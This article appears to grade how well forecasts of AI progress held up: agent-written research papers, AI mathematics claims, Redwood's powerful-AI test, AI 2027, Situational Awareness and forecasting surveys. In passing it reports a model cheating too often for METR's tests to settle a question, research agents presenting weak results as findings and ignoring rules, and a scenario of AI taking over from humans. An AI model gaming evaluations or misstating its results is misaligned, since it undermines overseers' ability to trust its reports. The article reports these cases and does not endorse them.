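1. Find a good research paper that its authors have submitted to a conference but not made public, so that no agent can look up the answer.
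2. Give an agent the paper's main question, but not its methods or findings.
3. Let the agent work alone for six days, with $3,000 of AI use, further credit for running experiments, and open access to the web.
4. Ask the paper's authors to review the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents completed all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both papers outright, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

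The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They stopped with hours left and more than half of the AI budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also ignored the paper's length limit.

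The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, where a person might have redesigned the experiment. This was a failure to manage the project rather than to carry out its individual tasks.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But both rejections were clear, and the agents broke rules that are not a matter of taste. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether the software around Claude had caused the failures, and saw nearly all of them again.

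In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page safety document, and METR's tests couldn't settle the matter because the model cheated too often. Even if the model did help, that is compatible with failing to write a good paper, since people had chosen the training run and could measure whether it worked.

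AI-written papers had done better with reviewers who didn't know their origin. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A major language-processing conference accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Such successes are hard to interpret because a company can submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one in. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

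Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers. Until someone does, the rejections show only what agents could do in mid-2026, not at the end of the year.

### Mathematics

Mathematics suits AI much better than open-ended experiments do. Its questions are often decades old, so the system doesn't need to choose one, and a proof is either valid or not.

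Claims that AI has made mathematical discoveries still need careful checking. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing solutions he hadn't known about. "Open" meant only that the website listed no solution. GPT-5 had been useful as a research assistant, but it had not discovered the solutions itself. In January 2026, however, the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved another Erdős problem more or less by itself, and he knew of no earlier publication of the result.

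OpenAI made a far larger claim in September, that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The problem is, roughly, to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down and produce infinite speeds. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Before September, mathematicians had agreed on a solution to only one of them.

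The claim may well be right, but mathematicians haven't confirmed it. Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* on 24 October that the model "seems" to have solved the problem and that formal validation could take several years. Part of the delay comes from the prize rules, which require that at least two years pass after publication and that mathematicians generally accept the proof. The institute therefore can't recognise the result before late 2028.

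On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the same model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

A Lean proof rules out most mistakes in the reasoning, but someone has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. A model that defined a term too narrowly could prove an easier statement instead. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, as Weil's example shows, or whether anyone will find it interesting. Mathematicians will need much longer to judge this for 722 manuscripts than OpenAI took to post them. The evidence so far doesn't support Todd's claim that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by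 October.

A single new result would be enough to fulfill Altman's forecast that 2026 would bring "systems that can figure out novel insights", and the January result on the Erdős problem probably qualifies. His forecast was right if judged by what AI systems have demonstrated. Anthropic's "pioneers" stage also looks likely to arrive on time in mathematics, and perhaps a year early if the Navier–Stokes proof holds, although a model other than Claude produced that proof.

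### The disputed enzyme

Discoveries in biology are harder to attribute. Anthropic announced on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

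Both accounts could be true if "helped" means that Claude added something to what the group already knew, but not if Claude was supposed to have made the discovery independently. To decide which it was, someone would need to know what the researchers had told Claude and which conclusions it reached without them. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents only the research question. Until someone separates Claude's contribution from the researchers' in a similar way, the enzyme is poor evidence of AI doing biology by itself.

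### Making "powerful AI" testable

The powerful AI that Anthropic forecasts would go far beyond any of the results so far. In March 2025 the company told the American government that it expected such systems, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in late 2026 or early 2027. They would be able to use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting weeks, and run in millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

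Redwood Research tried to turn the description into a forecast that could fail. It proposed that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- advance AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do now;
- do virtually all the remote work of a typical company or laboratory in most scientific fields;
- do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Redwood Research stressed the first because employees of AI companies could judge it fairly easily.

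Redwood Research also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. Anthropic wrote in a blog post that it "expects" powerful AI by then, but wrote in its formal submission that such systems "could" emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research assigned Anthropic a probability of about 50% and put its own at 6%. The 50% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives by the deadline. The 6% forecast will score 0.004 if it doesn't arrive and 0.88 if it does.

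Since Anthropic had published few intermediate forecasts, Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen on the way.

| Date | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes | Speed of engineers compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A day's work | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks' work | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Many months' work | About 5 times |
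| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | AI no longer needs the engineers |

Progress has fallen far behind the middle column. In September, when agents were supposed to be finishing projects of many months, OpenAI's agents still needed help with most of the half-day tasks they completed. A gap between OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly explain a difference that large. The last column looks quite different, because Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 12 times in October, more than double the figure for September. Their reports are weak evidence, and they may reflect many small tasks that AI does almost instantly, which can make people feel much faster even if they can't leave the AI alone with a large project.

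Redwood Research doubted the forecast mainly because it required much faster progress than any trend suggested. It expected METR's 50% time horizon to reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of what automating all engineering would require. It thought AI would do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, and that an AI that matched decent engineers would still be worse than the best ones. It also thought the last few skills might take a long time, and a system that can do 95% of a job still needs someone for the other 5%. Finally, it thought that automating everything else in Anthropic's description might take one to four years longer than automating engineering.

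It took one counterargument fairly seriously. In the spring of 2024 AI could barely do software engineering as an agent, and by late 2025 it was decent at many kinds. Another year and a half at that rate might be enough, regardless of what the trend in time horizons suggested.

Progress in 2026 fell between what Redwood Research and Anthropic had expected. In May, METR recorded a time horizon of at least 16 hours, more than half a year earlier than Redwood's trend had predicted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate of the speedup is well above that. Redwood had said in advance that after such a result it would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and that Anthropic should expect it later.

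The late-2026 part of Anthropic's range is nearly over, and in October people were still directing the company's research. The forecast could come true in the first half of 2027 only if the remaining work were finished extremely quickly. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. thezvi, one of the most alarmed commentators, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, which could still be after the July deadline.

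### An AI that runs an organisation

Nothing yet resembles OpenAI's fifth level, AI that does the work of an organisation. Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents are as numerous as the staff of a large company, but people at Anthropic decide what to research, how to divide the computing power and which models to sell. An organisation also has to notice when its plans are failing, and the agents in Kirgis's experiment did this badly.

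The closest trials have been very small. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people filled the shelves. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and partly because it sold metal cubes below cost.

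## How accurate were the detailed year-by-year scenarios?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes a far larger operation than the small shop that Claude ran at a loss. In its scenario for June 2027, 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 work inside a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, and are organized like a corporation with its own managers and divisions. That month is still in the future, but the scenario covers 2025 and 2026 in similar detail, so readers can already check much of it.

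### Writing one year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, explained the method in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), an essay he published more than a year before ChatGPT came out:

1. Write the most plausible account of the next year.
2. Treat that account as if it had happened. Forecasters call this conditioning on it.
3. Write the most plausible account of the year after, and repeat.

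Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* the same way. When they reached the end, they scrapped the story and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores.

Writing a scenario year by year makes writers answer questions they could skip if they only listed dates. In an interview about his 2021 essay for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said he had thought about how chatbots would describe their own feelings only because he had reached that point in the story. He also said that writing out each step can show that a future is more plausible than it seemed, or that it has plot holes nobody can fix.

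The main drawback of these scenarios is that each year builds on the one before, so if the account of 2025 is wrong, the account of 2026 starts from false assumptions.

### Grading a story that is bound to be wrong

If a scenario contains ten claims, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The writer should still expect several to come true, so it makes sense to grade the claims one by one. The total can be misleading, though, because the claims depend on one another and a single good guess can produce several hits.

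The date in a story's title can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, with 30% left for later or never. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027, but the chance that the event happens by the end of that year is 35%. The cumulative chance passes 50% in 2028, which is the median.

The original text of *AI 2027* describes a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. The forecasters' model gave 2027 as the most likely year for its arrival and 2028 as the median, while their personal medians ranged from 2028 to 2030. They set the story in the most likely year, which many readers took to mean that they expected everything to happen by then. In November 2025 they added a note near the top to correct this.

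### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Collier called the 2021 essay's predictions "frighteningly accurate". Many of them were.

| Year in the essay | What Kokotajlo wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but erratic, and people pay for them | OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November |
| 2022 | The first "bureaucracies" of models appear, but aren't very useful | AutoGPT appeared in 2023, and useful products in 2025 |
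| 2023 | AI companies earn enough to recover their training costs within about a year | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | This began in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| 2025 | Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 |
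| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | A system called Cicero roughly managed this in 2022 |
| 2026 | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | True for programmers, less so for other people |

Kokotajlo worked out the order in which technologies would arrive by asking what each would make possible next. A model that predicts text well can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself while it solves a problem, and several such models can divide the work in a multi-agent system, which he called a "bureaucracy." The products came in roughly that order. He thinks he was partly lucky with the exact years.

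His account of 2026 is harder to grade. The assistants in it do "various serious economic tasks", as coding agents now do. But one of his examples is a person asking a chatbot to order toothpaste and an air purifier, and few people shopped that way when OpenAI pulled back from Instant Checkout in March.

### What he got wrong

Kokotajlo's largest error was about propaganda. In the essay, AI becomes so good at persuasion and censorship that by 2026 the internet has split into four territories, two of them run by the Western left and right. A "Christian Coalition" has its own email program, social network and payment system. Nothing like this happened. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but also that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. The second answer is too generous, because people would have noticed four separate internets even if they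 didn't notice the persuasion.

Kokotajlo also expected the industry to build chip factories much faster than it did. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid progress in AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had predicted no self-driving cars. He had written in his entry for 2023 that they didn't seem to be coming "anytime soon", but by the end of 2025 Waymo was running driverless taxis in several American cities. That prediction was too pessimistic, which is some evidence against Collier's suggestion.

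He correctly predicted that agents would arrive around 2025, but his third miss was about how they would be trained, which also made him wrong about some of what they would be good at. In his story, developers train agents by having them play games, first Diplomacy and then many others, so by 2026 people have AI companions that play video games with them and chat about the game. AI companies instead trained agents on mathematics, programming and web research. Companions for video games never became a major product, partly because it is expensive for a model to process a moving screen.

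Other passages were also less accurate. In his entry for 2024, he wrote that chatbots had already captured most of their likely users, but ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million to 800 million during 2025. He also mentioned "Harris' election", but Harris lost in 2024.

Kokotajlo himself gave most of these grades, in a conversation with an interviewer who admired the essay. He said that some of his predictions weren't quantitative enough to judge properly. There is also a selection effect, because interviewers seek out forecasters whose predictions turned out well. Still, few other people published anything nearly as detailed in 2021, and he asked critics to judge him by that standard.

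The essay also stops before the most extreme events in Kokotajlo's forecast. He said in a later comment that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over from humans, so readers who found the published years sensible were agreeing with only the first part. *AI 2027* covers the later part, which he thinks may be harder to get right because it requires more technological leaps in fewer years. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that they had no illusions about getting "as lucky as last time".

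### *AI 2027* on the year 2025

The scenario's passage on mid-2025 is titled "Stumbling Agents". In it, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. Coding agents get much less publicity but start to change programming. The agents are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month.

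The AI Futures Project judged most of this correct, and the year's products support that. But some of it was easy to predict, because OpenAI had been selling Operator for $200 a month since January, more than two months before the scenario came out. The group found two clear differences from the scenario. Few people gave coding agents instructions through office chat programs, and the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, not the predicted three to nine.

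The numbers are a better test. In the margin notes, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. This benchmark asks AI to fix real problems in existing software. The best score was 72% when they wrote, and it had reached only 74.5% by the date of the forecast. The pace ratio uses the gains from that starting point:

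- Predicted gain: 85 − 72 = 13 points
- Actual gain: 74.5 − 72 = 2.5 points
- Pace: 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

Progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted. The best score at the end of the year was 81%, still below the forecast for the summer. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey also overestimated the score, predicting 88% for December.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation was $500 billion in October, while in the scenario OpenBrain reaches $1 trillion by early 2026. The group thought that growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, with one possible exception. OpenBrain's public model at the end of 2025 was trained with 10²⁷ operations, 50 times as many as GPT-4. The group's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February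 2025, but it was extremely uncertain about this.

In February 2026 the group combined these results into an overall figure of roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It raised the figure to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August. At 75%, the scenario's advance from automated coding to superintelligence would begin around August 2027 and end around December 2028. This average is useful for adjusting dates, but it hides the gap between one measure that ran at a fifth of the predicted speed and another that was slightly ahead.

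### The curve that was drawn wrongly

The most important number behind the scenario is the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, measured in human working time. In the original text, it starts at 30 minutes and first doubles in four months. Each later doubling is 15% easier, which we can treat as taking 15% less time. A superhuman coder needs a horizon of a little over a year at 80% reliability. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and 30 minutes must double about 12 times to reach it. In months, this takes:

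4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 22.9

Counting from April 2025, this gives March 2027, the month the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario. If every doubling took four months, the same 12 doublings would take four years and end in April 2029. The assumption that doublings speed up therefore brings the date forward by about two years.

The authors gave three reasons for it. They thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks was a smaller step for people than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. They also expected AI to help with AI research, and they noted that horizons had grown faster since 2024 than before. All three are reasonable, but none justifies choosing 15% over 5% or 25%.

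The group also made a mistake in its original graph. The line didn't come from the model, and the group replaced it in December 2025. The 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the original line, but 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the model.

The 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast that the group published, because it is based on the original line, which readers saw in April 2025. The second figure suggests that the model was better than the graph, but it deserves less credit because the group published that path only after eight months of results had come in.

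### The end of 2026

In the late-2026 passage, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, AI takes some jobs and the stock market booms. The group also calculated the values that some of its measures should reach by the end of the year.

| At the end of 2026 in the scenario | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion | Anthropic's third quarter equals about $67 billion a year |
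| AI makes progress in algorithms 1.9 times as fast | METR's estimate for Anthropic implies about 2.4 times |
| AI can do three-week coding tasks with 80% reliability | Claude Opus 4.6 managed little more than an hour in February |
| The stock market has risen 30% during the year | It fell sharply in November |
| The job market for junior programmers is "in turmoil" | Young workers in exposed jobs have lost ground |

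The revenue forecast was too low. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Zvi's *AI #190*. That is nearly half of the $35 billion forecast for OpenBrain in all of 2026.

The stock market forecast can't be judged without the year's final figures, but in late November Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that prices had fallen far enough for President Trump to intervene. The claim about junior programmers is partly right, because among exposed workers, only the young have clearly lost ground. The word "turmoil" is also vague enough to cover almost any bad year for graduates.

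The scenario's account of 2026 includes no mathematical discoveries, even in its more dramatic parts. Zvi reported in November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians accept the proof, AI will have made a discovery in 2026 that the scenario didn't predict. This doesn't affect the pace ratio, which covers only predicted developments.

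### Ahead on speed, behind on task length

The second and third rows of the table seem to contradict each other. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) relied on the second. It used METR's finding that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast to calculate that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.

A rougher calculation gives a smaller lead. In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, which AI speeds up, and the rest comes from more computing power, which it doesn't. If AI makes algorithmic progress m times as fast, overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5m times as fast, so an overall speedup of 1.7 requires an m of 2.4. OpenBrain's m is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic in October would be two or three months ahead of OpenBrain.

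At the low end of METR's wide range, Anthropic's progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that gain, m would be about 1.5, the level OpenBrain reaches in early 2026. Anthropic would then be more than half a year behind the scenario instead of ahead of it.

Naam relied on evidence closer to the third row. He cited the 80% time horizon in OpenAI's own research, which grew slowly and fell further behind *AI 2027* between June and October. He blamed the forecasters' dependence on benchmarks, though he also called many of their predictions "stunningly accurate".

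The two findings can both be true. Naam had data from OpenAI and Google but little from Anthropic, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. They also measure different things, the speed of a company's progress and the length of task its agents can finish. This difference matters a great deal for 2027, because the scenario's later months depend on agents that carry out long projects, as well as people who work faster.

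### Critics of the grading

The speed-up from AI is the hardest measure to grade. In February the group marked it as well behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. A reader objected that nearly all the evidence was people's own impressions, and that Anthropic's staff had reported gains of 30% to 700%. The only study to time people at work had found that AI slowed them down. Replying to another critic, one author agreed that nobody can observe this measure directly and that the figure is partly an educated guess.

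That reply is fair, but if the measure was too uncertain to count heavily against the scenario in February, it should not count heavily for the scenario now that it is favourable.

Another reader asked how the group could estimate the leader's advantage at zero to two months without naming the leader. He doubted that any company was ahead overall, because different companies were better at different things. This objection applies to the forecast as much as to the grade, because the scenario puts one fictional company in front and doesn't account for a lead that depends on the task.

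The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have moved a lot, shifting later during 2025. In August 2026 the group said that its forecasts had changed little and were now slightly earlier. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world, would arrive before 2029. By November everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

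Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agreed with the direction of the change, but asked why forecasters had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about themselves. One of the forecasters had at least said beforehand what would be more persuasive, writing in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers would be significantly better evidence than time horizons. METR's estimate is the nearest thing to that so far, but it is a single, uncertain estimate.

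### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the 165-page essay from 2024 that forecast a drop-in remote worker, is an argument rather than a story, but it has enough dated predictions to check. He predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, by which he meant roughly a model that could do the work of an AI researcher. He also predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China.

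He got his dates by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He expected more computing power and better algorithms to each add half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2), for a combined factor of ten. Nathan Delisle checked these figures in June 2025 and found the overall pace roughly right. Individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, which at this pace means up to six months early or late.

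Two broader assessments followed in 2026. In March, *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) found that investment and algorithms were ahead of the essay's predictions and that benchmark scores had broadly met them. The remote worker had not arrived, and governments had responded more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. In June, a forum user named Edison published a scorecard with three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

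Both of these assessments relied heavily on AI. Harris wrote the prompts and worked on the presentation, while Claude did the analysis and Google's Gemini criticised it. Edison disclosed that Claude had helped substantially with the research and writing. The two assessments shouldn't count as independent opinions, since both used Claude and Edison had read Harris's. When a reader questioned the findings on China, Harris posted Claude's reply because he didn't have a developed view of his own. He also thought an earlier one-year review looked more careful than his.

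Some verdicts changed quickly. Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. Harris at first called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. He softened the wording after a reader replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, especially with months to go. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $67 billion a year, and the industry probably passed $100 billion close to the date Aschenbrenner gave.

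Aschenbrenner's clearest miss is now his forecast about open models, which anyone can download and run. He expected them to fade as American companies kept their best methods secret, but Edison estimated in June that the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading American models. This matters because much of the essay's case for locking down AI laboratories assumes that secrecy would keep China well behind.

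The arms race he predicted is harder to judge. Harris counted smuggled chips, a conviction for stealing Google's secrets and statements by both governments as evidence for it. JoshYou, another reader, replied in April that Chinese companies had become more competitive but that China was spending very little on AI compared with the United States. The Chinese government was even delaying imports of Nvidia's chips. That also counts against *AI 2027*, in which China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 and begins to gather nearly half of its AI computing power under one company.

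Aschenbrenner's main forecast, AGI by 2027, has about a year left. Harris wrote in March that the forecast had looked implausible six months earlier, but that recent progress in software engineering had made it credible again.

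## Did surveys and forecasting panels do better than company leaders?

Aschenbrenner worked out his date alone, by extending two trends. Surveys and panels collect estimates from hundreds of people, so one person's enthusiasm counts for less. Participants also usually forecast a number for a fixed date, which is much easier to grade than a chief executive's remark that something "may" happen.

One survey's forecasts of AI's test scores were fairly accurate, while a more expert panel's forecasts were often far too low. Nearly everyone underestimated revenue, apparently including the AI companies. But the surveys had few questions about how soon people would hand work over to agents, which is what company leaders got most wrong.

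### 421 forecasts for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through its newsletter and X account. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their answers therefore don't represent the views of AI researchers or the public.

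| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| RE-Bench: machine learning engineering, where 1 is a strong human result | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
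| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

The pace ratio here is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain.

OSWorld is the closest of these tests to booking a trip. A typical task is adding page numbers to a document. Respondents underestimated the score, yet few people used agents that operate websites that year. Even someone who knew the OSWorld result in advance could have badly overestimated how many people would use such agents. An agent that scores 72.6% fails more than a quarter of these simple tasks, and an agent can do many of the tasks by typing commands, without looking at the screen. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July, so the first and last scores come from rather different tests.

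SWE-bench Verified is closer to what coding agents do at work, although each task is small and automatic tests decide whether the repair is right. Respondents overestimated progress on it. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that this score didn't count because o3 had five attempts at each problem, and a programmer at work has no hidden tests to show which of five repairs is correct. But many respondents had seen the figure, and if 71.7% is the starting point, the pace ratio falls to just under 0.6.

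The Cybench forecast had the opposite problem. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that US government testers had already measured 45%. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 86% of these ranges contained the OSWorld score, 70% contained the Cybench score and only 58% contained the revenue figure. Everyone was forecasting the same few numbers, so one surprising result could fall outside many ranges at once. Still, the ranges were about the right width for most benchmarks and much too narrow for revenue.

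The survey respondents' accuracy on OpenAI's risk ratings depends on how the resolution rule for one question is read. In mid-2025 AI Digest expected to leave the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unresolved, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Epoch later listed the answer as "yes". The average Brier score for all three risk questions is 0.26, slightly worse than a coin toss, but leaving that question out lowers it to 0.14, which is clearly better.

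The respondents' accuracy on benchmarks is little evidence of whether human-level AI will arrive by 2030, as half of them expected. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that their good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest it will. But those who expected it later forecast the benchmarks just as well.

### Why revenue surprised almost everyone

The $4.7 billion that AI Digest gave as the companies' current revenue was out of date. Most of it was OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw, and the error splits roughly as follows:

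- With the right starting figure, the same growth would have given 3.4 × 6.4 ≈ $21.8 billion, so the old figure explains about $5.8 billion of the miss.
- The other $8.6 billion comes from growth, which was about 4.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

Respondents might also have confused annualised revenue with revenue over the whole year, though only two of the 33 who explained their forecasts clearly did. The common assumption that sales would keep doubling or tripling was reasonable, since revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly tripled in 2024, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch, 2026).

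Growth then sped up again. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The combined figure is slightly inconsistent because, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, much as ChatGPT did in 2022.

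The companies seem to have been too cautious as well. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for revenue growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic projected four times or less. Anthropic started the year at about $9 billion, so fourfold growth would have taken it to about $36 billion by December. It had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Companies have reason to budget below their best guess, because overestimating revenue does them more harm than underestimating it. Even so, these figures suggest that AI companies don't always exaggerate.

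Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. Todd, who reports that figure, forecast $225 billion for the leading companies. Revenue would have to slightly more than double between August and December to reach his forecast, about as fast as it had been growing since March.

### A trend line instead of a crowd

In early 2025 Pimpale and colleagues, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to forecast agents' benchmark scores without asking anybody's opinion. They tested six methods on 38 existing models and chose one with two steps:

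1. Extend the trend in models' Elo ratings over time. Elo is the system that ranks chess players, and here people choose the better of two chatbots' answers.
2. Use the past relationship between Elo ratings and a benchmark to turn the predicted rating into a score.

For the start of 2026, this gave 87% on SWE-bench Verified for the best agents and 54% for ordinary models in a simple set-up. The best agents reached 80.9%, about six points below the trend line and about seven below the forecast by AI Digest's respondents. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because it left out the gains from letting models think for longer, but it was too high even without those gains.

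The method depends on chatbot ratings continuing to predict how well agents work. That may not hold, because a model can become more pleasant to talk to without getting better at repairing software. But readers can check each step of the method separately, which they can't do with a survey response whose only explanation is "this was a naive guess".

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group, chose its respondents more carefully. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks the same people new questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. The panel had 339 experts, including 119 who work on AI policy and 68 economists. The others were computer scientists and people in the AI industry. The institute also asked 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the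 public, whose answers it weighted to match the American population. Many members of the public had taken part in earlier research, so they were probably more interested in such questions than most people.

Surveying the same people again shows whether opinions have changed or only the sample has. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this may also help identify which experts respond best to new evidence. Repeat surveys still have other problems, such as the effect of a question's wording.

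| LEAP question | Median expert | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American work hours assisted by generative AI in 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May |

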